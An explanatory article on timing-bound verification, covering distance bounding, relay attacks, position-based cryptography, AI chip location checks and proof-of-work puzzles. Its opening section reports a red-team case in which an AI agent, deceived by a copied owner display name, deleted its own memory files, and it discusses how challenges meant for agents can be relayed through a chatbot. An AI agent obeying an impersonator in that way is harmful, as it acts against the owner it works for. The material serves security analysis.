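# Timing-bound verification: what time and computation limits can show about people, AI agents and models

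## What can a time limit prove about the party on the other end?

Timing-bound verification checks a claim about a remote party by measuring when its answers arrive, or by considering how much computation or waiting they must have required. Engineers developed the older forms for contactless payment cards, door locks and spam control. More recently, researchers have tried to use time limits to recognise AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them take actions such as making web requests.

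Suppose an AI agent working for a travel firm is about to send a customer's passport details to a stranger on the network that has introduced itself as an airline's booking agent. The sender may be that agent, but it could also be a person at a keyboard or a script, an automated program that follows fixed rules and uses no language model. *AgentDID* (2026), which proposes a way for one agent to check another before they interact, lists among its threats an adversary who presents a fake agent under a legitimate identity. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test in which a simpler impersonation worked. An experimenter copied the display name of an agent's owner, opened a new private channel, and got the agent to delete its own memory files.

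The verifier is the party that checks a claim, and the prover is the party that tries to satisfy the check. When two agents check each other, each is both. The check is usually a challenge-response exchange, in which the verifier sends a fresh, unpredictable challenge and the prover must answer it. The challenge must be unpredictable because a prover that could guess it could prepare its answer, or even send it, before the challenge arrived. The verifier measures the round-trip time from sending the challenge to receiving the answer, which includes both travel and processing. It accepts if the answer is right and the round-trip time is at most a time bound, τ.

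Such a test can accept a party that should fail, which is called a false acceptance and here would give an impostor a passport number. It can also reject a party that should pass. This is called a false rejection, and here the airline's real agent would lose a booking.

### What the test might be a test of

People use the word "verify" for several quite different claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence at all for another. A test that uses time or computation might support any of these:

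- The prover is near. No signal outruns light, so a quick reply sets a ceiling on the distance. Distance-bounding protocols work this way.
- The prover has spent computation. A proof of work is a puzzle that is costly to solve and cheap to check, and the correct solution is itself the evidence.
- Time has passed. Cryptographers believe that solving a time-lock puzzle takes a long chain of steps that cannot be done in parallel.
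- The prover's machine runs certain code. Evidence of this kind, given to someone who cannot inspect the machine, goes by the name of attestation. The timed version relies on altered code taking longer.
- A person is answering. CAPTCHAs, the familiar picture and text puzzles on websites, try to show this with tasks that people find easy and programs of the day find hard.
- An AI agent is answering.
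- A particular language model is answering, and not a cheaper or altered one.

A timed test can prove less than its designers claim. Several hobbyist projects have built reverse CAPTCHAs, tests meant to admit AI agents and keep people out, that ask for a piece of cryptographic arithmetic within a short time. *aCAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a more demanding test of the same kind, points out that a ten-line script passes them. A correct answer shows that the other party used a computer, which was never in doubt, but not that the party is an AI agent.

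### Why a credential does not settle the matter

Instead of setting a time limit, a service could check a credential, which is a key, token or certificate. A credential shows who enrolled a party, but not what kind of party is using it now. Xu and colleagues observe that one operator can enrol a person, a script and an AI agent and issue identical access tokens to all three. A service cannot tell them apart by checking the token.

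*Personhood credentials* (2024) probably has the most careful scheme for showing that a person is answering. An issuer checks once that an applicant is a real person who has not already received one of its credentials. The holder can then use the credential with many services without revealing a name. But because the check happens only at enrolment, someone else may be using the credential later. The paper expects "authentication farms", in which people verify accounts and then hand them to AI-powered users, wherever a service lets one credential open unlimited accounts. It also acknowledges that someone could give a single verified dating profile to an AI. Its remedy is to cap the number of accounts per person, which limits how much deception one person can carry out but does not show who is typing.

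World, the iris-scanning company that Sam Altman co-founded, has since turned the hand-over into a product. *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* (Snow, 2026) reports that someone World has verified can register one or more AI agents under a single ID, and each agent can then prove to a website that a real, unique person is behind it. A shop may well want to know that, but it isn't evidence that a person is answering.

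Credentials for agents have the same gap. A script can use an authenticated agent identity, just as a bot can log in with somebody's password. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) draws this analogy in arguing for a separate test. Shared credentials are also common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a figure of 45.6% for organisations that run their agents on shared API keys, the strings that programs use to log in to a service.

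Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four things that people tend to conflate when they refer to "the agent's identity": the trained model, the configured agent built on it, the process currently running, and the authority that a person or firm has delegated to it. A certificate for the running process can be valid without containing any information about the model inside. Developers describe their models in model cards, but these are only disclosures, with no cryptographic link to the model a provider has actually deployed.

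Registration alone did little to show who was posting on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. According to Snow, 1.6 million agents registered within days of its launch, and nobody, including the platform, could reliably tell which posts came from bots and which came from people pretending to be bots.

### The timing condition

A service generally cannot observe the computation behind a client. It has the client's messages and their times of arrival, and a timed test tries to get by on those. It sets a task and counts on the wrong kind of party being too slow at it. Write T_pass for the time that a party which should pass needs, and T_fail for the shortest time in which a party which should fail could produce a right answer. The test then needs

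T_pass ≪ τ ≪ T_fail

where ≪ means "far below". In *aCAPTCHA* the party that should pass is an AI agent and the party that should fail is a person, so the condition becomes T_AI ≪ τ ≪ T_human.

Both times vary. Networks stall, some agents run on slower models, and the same agent takes longer on some questions than on others. A false rejection happens when a deserving party answers after τ or answers wrongly. A false acceptance happens when an undeserving party answers correctly before τ, whether through speed, luck or advance knowledge. Raising τ lets in more slow but deserving parties, but it also gives undeserving ones longer to work. How well a time limit separates the two groups therefore depends on the slowest deserving party and the fastest undeserving one, and average times can mislead.

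The trial in *aCAPTCHA* shows how much a median time can mislead. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had to read technical passages of roughly 500 words and answer a question on each, over three rounds. Its median time was 7.1 seconds a round, but a 15-second limit would fail 2 of the 20 sessions, because each had at least one round that ran longer and one late round fails the session. Simulated human times did not drop below about 80 seconds. The paper concludes that any time limit τ between 16 and 89 seconds would pass more than 95% of agent sessions and fewer than 5% of human attempts. That is a wide margin, but the human times are based on published reading and typing speeds, not on people who took the test.

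Establishing T_fail is generally the hard part. A verifier can time as many honest provers as it likes, but it can't count on impostors to show how fast they can be, so it has to argue for a lower limit on their time. For distance, the argument rests on the speed of light, which is about as firm a basis as possible. For human readers, it rests on decades of reading research, which is decent evidence about people who read. For scripts, Xu and colleagues instead assume that a program with fixed rules cannot understand the passage, however long it has. A test can therefore rest partly on physics or physiology and partly on an assumption about what software can do, and the value of τ affects only the first part.

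### Fast can be shown, slow cannot

If a correct answer arrives before the deadline, the verifier learns that the prover had a right answer to this challenge available by then. The verifier learns almost nothing from a late answer, because the prover may be slow, the network may have stalled, or a fast prover may have waited. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015) acknowledges that, strictly speaking, distance-bounding protocols detect unexpected delay, from which the verifier concludes that an attack might have occurred.

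Time evidence is one-sided because a party can delay its answer but cannot answer a challenge before it arrives, except by a lucky guess. *GDB* (Capkun, El Defrawy and Tsudik, 2010) explains that in distance bounding, a prover can therefore always seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. The protocol thus gives only an upper limit on distance.

The same asymmetry makes it hard to recognise people by their slowness. Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which proposed judging machines by their conversation, includes a sample dialogue in which the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The reply, after a pause of about 30 seconds, is 105621, but the correct answer is 105721. A machine could produce both the pause and the mistake on purpose, and the transcript would not reveal it. A rule that admits only slow answers therefore excludes only machines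 whose operators have not added a delay. A deadline can show that a person is answering only if people finish the task sooner than machines do. Slowness is also weak evidence that a provider is running a large model, since a provider that has substituted a small, fast one can send its text more slowly.

A solved time-lock puzzle is evidence that time has passed, but it doesn't show whether the solver was slow. The evidence depends on the belief that nobody could have completed the steps much faster, and that minimum time applies to every solver. A prover that finished yesterday and withheld the answer looks the same as one that finished a second ago.

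### Two grandmasters and a novice

A timely answer also doesn't show where the prover got it. The standard example is the chess grandmaster problem, described by John Conway in 1976 and retold in *Security of Distance-Bounding* (Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues, 2017). A novice challenges two grandmasters to games of chess by post. In the version in *Multichannel protocols to prevent relay attacks*, the novice plays white in one game and black in the other. The novice copies each grandmaster's moves into letters to the other, so the grandmasters are playing each other. The novice gets either two draws or one win and one loss, which is remarkable for someone who can barely play.

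Each grandmaster has good evidence that the moves come from a very strong player but is wrong about who that player is. In a relay attack like this one, someone passes a challenge to another party who can answer it, then returns the answer as their own. Cryptographers classify these attacks further by which parties are complicit. Neither harder questions nor encryption prevents a relay attack, because the relaying party can pass on genuine messages without understanding or decrypting them.

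The detour takes time, however, and a timed test can use that delay to detect it. Postal chess allows days for a move, so the delay from an extra letter looks the same as a grandmaster's thinking time. The verifier can notice a detour only if honest answers take a short and predictable time. Designers of distance-bounding protocols therefore keep the prover's computation to almost nothing. A question that takes a language model several seconds, with the time varying from one occasion to the next, is far from meeting this condition.

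A person could receive a challenge meant for AI agents, paste it into a chatbot and send back the output. The person is then the novice and the chatbot is the grandmaster. Xu and colleagues answer that a human at any link of the chain will push the total time past τ, and that if the chain does finish in time, the model must have handled everything itself and so counts as an agent. The first claim needs more support than they give it. Their lower limit for an average passage, about 148 seconds a round, consists almost entirely of the time to read the passage and type the answer, and a person who pastes does neither. Their simulated humans all read unaided. For a person with a chatbot, T_fail is the time to copy, wait for the model and paste, which is much shorter.

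Whether pasting the challenge into a chatbot is cheating depends on what the verifier wants to establish. Xu and Li ask for evidence of "language model participation", which they define as model output being used to interpret information, choose an action or produce a response. A person who passes on a chatbot's answer meets that definition without cheating. The travel firm is about to send out a passport number, so it presumably wants to know whether it is dealing with an autonomous agent or a person using a chatbot. A correct answer within τ is compatible with both.

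## How do distance-bounding protocols show that a device is near?

A contactless card answers a reader only from a few centimetres away, so shops and door locks treat a successful tap as evidence that the card is there. Two people with a radio link can fake this evidence. One holds a device that imitates a card against the reader. The other stands near the real card, perhaps behind its owner in a queue, with a device that imitates a reader. The two devices relay every message between the real card and the real reader, so the reader accepts the card even if it is on the other side of town. Hancke and Kuhn (2005), in *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol*, describe this relay attack on RFID tokens, the short-range radio chips inside contactless cards and door passes. Their defence, like that of every distance-bounding protocol, is to time the token's replies precisely enough to detect the delay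 that the relay adds.

### Turning a delay into a distance

Write t_m for the round-trip time, t_d for the part of it that the prover spends on processing, and c for the speed of light. The distance d is then

d = c × (t_m − t_d) / 2

The division by two accounts for the signal covering the distance twice. Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond, a billionth of a second, so a one-nanosecond error in the round-trip time shifts the calculated distance by about 15 cm. A one-microsecond error shifts it by 150 metres, and a one-millisecond error by 150 km.

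The verifier measures t_m with its own clock but must assume a value for t_d. Suppose it allows three milliseconds for a cryptographic calculation that an attacker's faster hardware can finish in two. The attacker can use the spare millisecond to relay the exchange to and from a card 150 km away. Hancke and Kuhn expect a cheap token to need several milliseconds for its cryptography, while the timing can tolerate variations of only tens of nanoseconds. Designers therefore move all the cryptography out of the timed part. A verifier that doesn't trust any estimate of t_d can set it to zero. The formula then overstates the distance of every honest prover, but no prover can appear closer than it is.

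Ordinary software can't time messages precisely enough for distance bounding, because each message passes through layers that handle collisions, errors and retransmission before it reaches an application, and each layer adds a delay. Standard contactless cards are also limited by their data channel, which has a bandwidth of about 300 kHz. The finest distance a channel can resolve is roughly the speed of light divided by its bandwidth, so such a card could be located only to within about a kilometre. Hancke and Kuhn propose using ultra-wideband radio instead, which uses very short pulses and can resolve distances down to centimetres.

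The signal also has to be the fastest one available to anybody, because a time limit bounds distance only if the verifier assumes the highest speed that a cheat could use. Ultrasound would allow a much cruder clock, since sound is about a million times slower than light, but an attacker can pick up the sound and send the message most of the way by radio, so that it arrives early.

### Brands and Chaum's protocol

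Stefan Brands and David Chaum published the first distance-bounding protocol in 1993. It has three stages:

1. The verifier generates a random string of n bits, C, and the prover generates another, R.
2. The verifier sends the first bit of C, and the prover immediately returns the first bit of R. They repeat this for all n bits, and the verifier times every round.
3. The prover sends a digital signature, or a similar tag that only the holder of its secret key could compute, covering both C and R. The verifier checks the signature against the bits it sent and received.

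In this version the prover's replies do not depend on the challenges. The verifier relies on both fast replies and a signature that the prover can send later without time pressure. Suppose a relay attacker stands beside the verifier while the real prover is far away. If the attacker forwards each challenge and waits for the reply, every reply is late. The attacker can instead collect the prover's bits in advance by sending it guessed challenges. But the prover then signs those guesses, and the signature fails unless every guess matches the bit that the verifier later sends. Each guess is right half the time, so the attacker succeeds with probability (1/2)^n.

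A distant prover could cheat this version without help. Its replies do not depend on the challenges, so it could send them early and seem close. Brands and Chaum therefore describe a variant for provers that the verifier does not trust. The prover first chooses a secret string M and sends a commitment to it, a short code that fixes M without revealing it. It then answers each challenge with the corresponding bit of M if the challenge is 0, or the opposite bit if the challenge is 1. The prover now has to see each challenge before it can be sure of the correct reply. At the end it reveals M, and the commitment prevents it from making up an M to fit the replies it sent.

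### Hancke and Kuhn's protocol

Twelve years later Hancke and Kuhn rearranged the work to suit a chip with no battery and very little computing power. The prover and verifier share a secret key and a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key. The verifier sends a nonce, a number it will never use again. Both sides feed the key and the nonce into the function and split the result into two n-bit strings, which the prover loads into two registers. The verifier does not time this setup, which may take several milliseconds.

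The rapid rounds follow. The verifier sends a random bit. If it is 0, the prover replies with the next bit of register 0, and if it is 1, with the next bit of register 1. The prover discards the bit it did not use. There is no signature at the end, because the verifier has computed the same registers and can check each reply directly. The paper's own example has eight rounds:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
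|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Register 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Challenge | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct reply | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A relay attacker can again send guessed challenges to the real token early. Half the time the guess is right, and the attacker already holds the correct reply. Otherwise, the token has thrown away the bit the attacker needs, so the attacker has to guess it and is right half the time. The chance of a correct reply in any one round is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, and the chance of getting through all n rounds is (3/4)^n.

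With 32 rounds, an attacker succeeds about 2 times in 10 billion against Brands and Chaum's protocol and about 1 time in 10,000 against Hancke and Kuhn's. The second rate might be low enough for an office door, where an attacker gets few tries before somebody notices, but it is weak protection for a payment system that handles millions of taps. Increasing Hancke and Kuhn's protocol to 78 rounds gives about the same protection as 32 rounds of Brands and Chaum's.

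The early-questioning attack would reveal both registers if the attacker could question the token twice with the same nonce, using opposite guesses the second time. Low-cost tokens take their clock from the reader's radio signal, so an attacker might try to speed one up enough to fit in both runs. Hancke and Kuhn rely on a filter that stops the token from running at double speed. Where a filter is impractical, they have the token contribute its own nonce, so a second run produces different registers.

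Radio noise forces the designer to balance the risk of rejecting honest cards against the risk of accepting attackers. Suppose noise corrupts 2% of the reply bits. A verifier that requires all 32 replies to be correct rejects an honest card about 48% of the time. If it accepts 30 out of 32, false rejections fall to about 2.6%, but the relay attacker's chance of success rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 150. The designer can restore the lost security by adding rounds. Hancke and Kuhn argue that noise favours their protocol over the older one, whose closing signature would fail on a single wrong bit unless the prover also resent all the bits over a slower, reliable channel.

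### Three kinds of fraud

Cryptographers name the attacks on these protocols after who is dishonest.

In distance fraud, a prover with a genuine key acts alone and pretends to be nearer than it is, as an employee would by clocking in from home. Such a prover must guess every bit in Brands and Chaum's second version because of the commitment. It can do somewhat better in Hancke and Kuhn's protocol because it knows both registers. Where they hold the same bit, as in rounds 4 and 7 of the example, it can send the correct reply before the challenge arrives. On average, this happens in half the rounds, and the prover guesses correctly in half of the rest, so a lone cheat also gets 3/4 of the rounds right.

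Mafia fraud is the relay attack, in which the prover and the verifier both follow the rules and the party between them cheats. Both protocols exist mainly to stop this attack.

In terrorist fraud, the legitimate prover is far away and helps an accomplice near the verifier pass as the prover, without handing over its long-term key. For example, an employee might want a friend to clock in for her today without enabling the friend to do it again tomorrow.

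Neither protocol prevents this. In Hancke and Kuhn's version, the distant employee can compute the two registers for today's nonce and send them to the friend before the rapid rounds begin. The friend, standing at the door, then answers every challenge correctly and on time. The registers are useless for any other nonce and reveal nothing about the key. In Brands and Chaum's version, the friend answers the rapid rounds and the employee signs the record afterwards, since the verifier doesn't time the signature. Hancke and Kuhn say that they assume the prover has no such helper. In this attack the verifier measures the time correctly and the replies do come from nearby, but it wrongly concludes that the holder of the key sent them.

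One defence discourages the prover from helping an accomplice by putting her private key at risk. *Distance-Bounding Proof of Knowledge Protocols to Avoid Terrorist Fraud Attacks* (Bussard and Bagga, 2004) links the reply bits to the prover's private key, so that anyone who holds both possible replies for every round can work out the key. The employee must then either give her friend the ability to clock in as her from then on or leave him to guess the replies. However, cryptographers have kept finding attacks against protocols that aim to stop all three frauds at once.

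It also deters only a prover who minds giving up the key. If the employee hands it over, the friend can do everything she can, and no exchange of messages can tell them apart. Cryptographers exclude that case from the definition of terrorist fraud because the only way to prevent it is to lock the key inside secure hardware from which its owner cannot copy it. The omission is reasonable for a door pass, since few people want to give away permanent access to their office. It is a much bigger gap for software, because copying a key to another server is easy and, judging by the figures on shared API keys, many organisations already routinely pass their agents' keys around.

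### Relays against real locks

Relay attacks moved quickly from theory to working equipment. Avoine's slides, *Relay Attacks and Distance Bounding Protocols in RFID Environments*, list a radio relay over 50 metres that Hancke built in 2005, and later relays that used mobile phones. They also report a test by Francillon, Danev and Capkun of ETH Zurich on ten keyless car systems, which unlock and start the car when the key is nearby, without the driver pressing anything. The relay attack worked on all ten.

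The cars had little chance of detecting the relay because it added so little delay. A key 50 metres away adds 100 metres to the signal's round trip, which takes a third of a microsecond. The relay's electronics add some delay too, but a lock that waits even one millisecond for its key allows about 3,000 times as long as the extra distance requires. Several carmakers have since begun to fit ultra-wideband keys, which time short radio pulses much as Hancke and Kuhn suggested. These radios can measure distance to within 30 cm or so, or about two nanoseconds of round-trip time, which is precise enough to distinguish a key in the house from one beside the car door.

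### Why more verifiers do not fix a position

One verifier can show that a prover is somewhere inside a sphere. If several verifiers in different places each run a distance-bounding protocol, the prover should be where all their spheres overlap, and with enough verifiers that region could be small. This seems to offer a way to verify an exact position. It might also seem to deal with the helpful accomplice, who cannot be close to every verifier at once.

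*Position Based Cryptography* (Chandran, Goyal and colleagues, 2009) proved that verifying a prover's position by timing replies does not work if several provers collude. In the simplest case, two verifiers are 1,200 metres apart, and a prover claims to be exactly halfway between them. Light takes two microseconds to reach that point from either end. If both verifiers send a message at time 0, an honest prover at the midpoint receives both at 2 microseconds and replies at once, and each verifier has the reply at 4 microseconds.

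Two accomplices can pass the same test with nobody at the midpoint. They stand on either side of it, each 300 metres from the midpoint and 300 metres from the nearer verifier. Each hears the nearer verifier's message at 1 microsecond and forwards it to the other. The accomplices are 600 metres apart, so both have both messages by 3 microseconds. Each then works out the reply the honest prover would have given and sends it to the nearer verifier. It arrives at 4 microseconds, exactly when a reply from the midpoint would have.

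The general proof uses the same trick in three dimensions. The accomplices are placed on a sphere around the claimed position, small enough to contain no verifier, with one wherever a line from a verifier to that position crosses the sphere. They share everything they hear and delay some messages so that they all have the same information at the same moment. Each then runs an exact copy of the honest prover, slightly late, and makes up the lost time by being closer to its verifier. The attack needs no more accomplices than there are verifiers.

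Under the theorem's assumptions, the prover's position is its only credential, so the accomplices have every secret an honest prover would have, and they may carry clones of its device. They can also stand wherever the attack requires and talk to each other over a channel that the verifiers do not notice. The verifiers' choice of codes makes no difference, because the accomplices never have to break one.

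Chandran and colleagues discuss several ways around the result. The verifiers could give every prover tamper-proof hardware that nobody can clone, which in effect brings back a credential. Earlier researchers had suggested hiding some of the verifiers, but the paper also reports attacks on those schemes in common settings where the prover learns whether it passed.

The paper gets around this by assuming a limit on how much data the cheats can store. One verifier broadcasts an enormous stream of random data, and another sends a short key that determines which parts of the stream matter. They time the two to meet at the claimed position, where an honest prover can combine them immediately. An accomplice nearer the first verifier receives the stream before the key. It has to decide what to keep without knowing which parts the key will select, and if it can keep only a fraction, it will almost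 certainly lack what it needs. An accomplice on the far side learns the key sooner but is too far away to reply in time. The mathematics is sound, but the storage limit is an assumption about the attackers' equipment, and attackers who can place radio receivers around a building can probably also afford good equipment.

Quantum signals are another candidate, since nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. But Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues show in *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* that cheaters can still defeat any such scheme if they share an unlimited supply of entangled particles.

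The theorem shows that extra verifiers and better clocks cannot replace knowing that only one device holds the key. Ordinary distance bounding is unaffected when the prover has not shared its key.

### From centimetres to countries

The same reasoning works over the internet, but in kilometres instead of centimetres. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of about 100 km. If a server gets a correct reply in 5 milliseconds, this shows that the replying machine is within about 500 km.

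That conclusion assumes the signal travelled by fibre. Microwave and laser links carry signals at nearly the speed of light, so a cheat who used one could be 50% farther away and still answer in time. The strict allowance is therefore 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time. Ultrasound cannot secure a door lock for the same reason, since a cheat could use a faster signal. Much more often, honest machines look more distant than they are, because cables rarely run straight and routers delay data. Congestion can only add time, so a sensible verifier sends many signals and keeps the shortest result.

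The leading proposal for using such delays concerns the chips that train and run AI models. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the rules by routing them through resellers in other countries. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. The true number is very uncertain because researchers have to extrapolate from the schemes that investigators happened to find.

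Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a check would work. A trusted "landmark server" at a known location sends a signal to a chip, the chip returns its authenticated identity, and the server measures the delay. Suppose an exporter has sold a chip to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, and the chip answers a server in that city within 5 milliseconds. Even if the signals travelled at the speed of light, the chip could not be more than 750 km away. The south coast of China is nearly 2,000 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, or about 20 through fibre. Officials could therefore rule out China, though they would not learn which building the chip is in.

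Satellite navigation would be far more precise, but its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to forge. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, instead favours measuring response delays, which are less precise but hard to fake. It recommends combining these measurements with a central registry of chips, so that regulators know which chips should respond and from where.

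How much the coarseness of delay measurements matters depends on geography. It hardly matters between Malaysia and China, which are separated by a sea. But Hong Kong borders the mainland city of Shenzhen, and moving a chip across that border would add a small fraction of a millisecond to its delay, less than an ordinary burst of network traffic adds. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, and delay measurements would be a poor way to find out whether they had left.

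Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, have made the most detailed comparison of timed signals with the alternatives. One of them, Jacob Feldgoise, told Tavenner that they assessed five kinds of method: physical inspections, inspections by post, inspections by video, inventory software, and automatic location systems such as satellite navigation and timed signals. Only physical inspections and timed signals met all four of their criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals in any of them, partly because sending a signal is much cheaper than sending an inspector abroad. Feldgoise also said that timed signals have "serious limitations", and recommended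 inspections as a follow-up.

He expects the benefit to be modest. A chip that answers from the wrong place, or stops answering, gives investigators a lead on where to go first, and smugglers have to spend money to get round the check. A missing answer has an innocent explanation as often as not, since data centres switch machines off, disconnect them from the network and scrap them.

A smuggler could not make a chip in China appear to still be in Malaysia by forwarding the signal, because, as with a distant card, the round trip takes too long. The scheme again depends on keeping the key secret, in this case from the chip's owner. An owner who could extract the key could install it on a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur, which would then give correct answers on time indefinitely.

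### Nvidia's software and the bills in Congress

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in question, already has some of the necessary tools. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that the company announced a product called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. It lets customers monitor their chips' performance across data centres, which could indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling. Customers use the software to monitor their own chips, so it is helpful when they are honest, but export enforcement mostly deals with dishonest customers.

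The main bill on the subject is the Chip Security Act. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* records that Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025 to require security mechanisms in advanced AI chips before export. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is more believable on the technical question, since measuring the delay to a known server is one of the oldest techniques on the internet. It is harder to establish from such discussions whether the chips could protect their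 keys from a determined owner.

Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism on exported chips, and it might not choose timed signals. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, also allows "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, sensibly objects to the word "periodic" because an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can rearrange the chips beforehand. A server can send its signals at random moments, which is one clear advantage of timing over a scheduled visit.

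Critics also worry about what else a mandatory mechanism might do. Nvidia has said that its chips should contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, responds by citing a clause that says the law does not require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". On that reading, the law would let officials learn that a chip had moved but would not disable it. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) also objects to the procedure, saying that passing the measure inside the annual defence bill has stifled debate.

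The likely route for the Chip Security Act is nevertheless the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Lawmakers have been trying to add it and two other chip bills to that act. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose agreement the leaders needed, and reports that they expected to release the text of the defence bill within days. As of 5 December, Congress had not passed the defence bill, and no US law required exporters to verify where their chips were.

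### Where the chip is and who is using it

Suppose the bill passes, the Commerce Department chooses timed signals, and a chip in Kuala Lumpur answers promptly every day for a year. Officials would then have good evidence that the chip had stayed in the region, but the timing wouldn't show who was using it. Crawford points out that some Chinese companies can use advanced computing power without taking delivery of a chip, by using machines in other countries.

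The timing cannot reveal such a customer, because it measures only how long the signal takes to travel between the landmark server and the chip, which are both in Malaysia. The customer's instructions arrive over a separate connection, so the server measures the same delay whether they come from an engineer in the next room or a company in Shanghai.

Timing the supposed airline agent would not help the travel firm's agent tell whether it really belonged to the airline. A reply within 2 milliseconds would place the machine that answered within 300 km, quite possibly in a large commercial data centre where anyone with a payment card can rent a server. Either the airline or an impostor could be running a booking agent there.

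## What does proof of work show about a client?

Distance-bounding protocols keep the prover's computation as small as possible, but in proof of work the verifier deliberately sets a calculation that takes the prover some computing effort. The idea came from email, where sending a message costs so little that a spammer can profit even if nearly everybody deletes it.

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed that a mail system accept a message only after the sender's machine had computed a "moderately hard, but not intractable" function. One of their candidates was extracting a square root modulo a large prime, which means finding a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by that prime. This takes roughly as many multiplications as the prime has binary digits, perhaps a thousand, but checking the answer takes only one.

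Adam Back's Hashcash, released in 1997, instead used a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length string of bits that looks random. The sender puts a number in the message's header and keeps changing it until the hash begins with enough zeros. The hashed text includes the recipient's address and the date, so a spammer can't reuse one solution for a million recipients.

### The arithmetic of a hash puzzle

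Each bit of a good hash is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so an attempt produces k leading zeros with probability 1/2^k. Nobody knows a better method than trying one input after another. Cook (2018) explains in *What is proof-of-work?* that a solver needs about 2^k attempts on average, while the verifier needs a single hash to check the result. For k = 16 the average is 65,536 attempts, and each additional leading zero required doubles it.

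How long that takes depends heavily on the equipment. A commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News, semiquaver, reported about 100,000 attempts a second in the browser of an iPhone 17. Code written for the phone's processor made over 200 million a second. Another commenter's three-year-old laptop solved a 24-bit puzzle in its browser in 8 seconds, which implies about 2 million attempts a second. A high-end graphics card can make roughly 20 billion a second.

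| Equipment | Attempts a second | Average time, k = 16 | Average time, k = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, in the browser | 100,000 | 0.66 s | 168 s |
| Laptop, in the browser | 2 million | 0.03 s | 8 s |
| Same phone, specialised code | 200 million | 0.0003 s | 0.08 s |
| Graphics card | 20 billion | 0.000003 s | 0.0008 s |

These figures are rough, and the laptop's comes from a single run. But the fastest and slowest rows differ by a factor of about 200,000, and two programs on the same phone differ by a factor of 2,000. A puzzle that takes a phone nearly three minutes takes a graphics card less than a thousandth of a second.

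The number of attempts a solver needs also depends on luck. The chance of needing more than m attempts is approximately e^(−m/2^k), so about 5% of solvers need more than three times the average. If a verifier gave the phone in the table 2 seconds to solve a 16-bit puzzle, it would reject about one honest solution in twenty. About one solver in a hundred finishes with less than 1% of the average work. A verifier can narrow the spread by setting sixteen 12-bit puzzles instead of one 16-bit puzzle. The average work stays the same, but the typical variation falls to a quarter of what it was.

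The attempts are also independent. A thousand machines working on separate ranges of numbers will finish about a thousand times sooner than one, so a solution is weak evidence of how much time has passed. Time-lock puzzles are meant to prevent people from splitting the work this way.

### Puzzles for a server under attack

People could also abuse services other than email with little effort. Juels and Brainard (1999), in *Client Puzzles*, compare the problem to a saboteur who telephones a restaurant and books every table under invented names. The calls take the saboteur almost no effort, and the restaurant has to turn real customers away. Attackers did the same to web servers by requesting connections and never completing them, while the server set memory aside for each one. The internet provider Panix was attacked this way in September 1996.

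Juels and Brainard proposed that the server send each client a small puzzle and set memory aside only after checking the solution. If a server has room for 10,000 unfinished connections and drops each one after 100 seconds, an attacker has to open 100 connections a second to keep it full, which one computer can easily do. If every connection also requires a tenth of a second of computation, the attacker needs ten processors working continuously, while an ordinary visitor loses a tenth of a second.

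The scheme also needs a deadline. In RSA Security's patent on the idea, *Cryptographic countermeasures against connection depletion attacks*, the server sets both a task and a time limit for completing it. Without the limit, an attacker could collect puzzles all week and then submit all the solutions at once.

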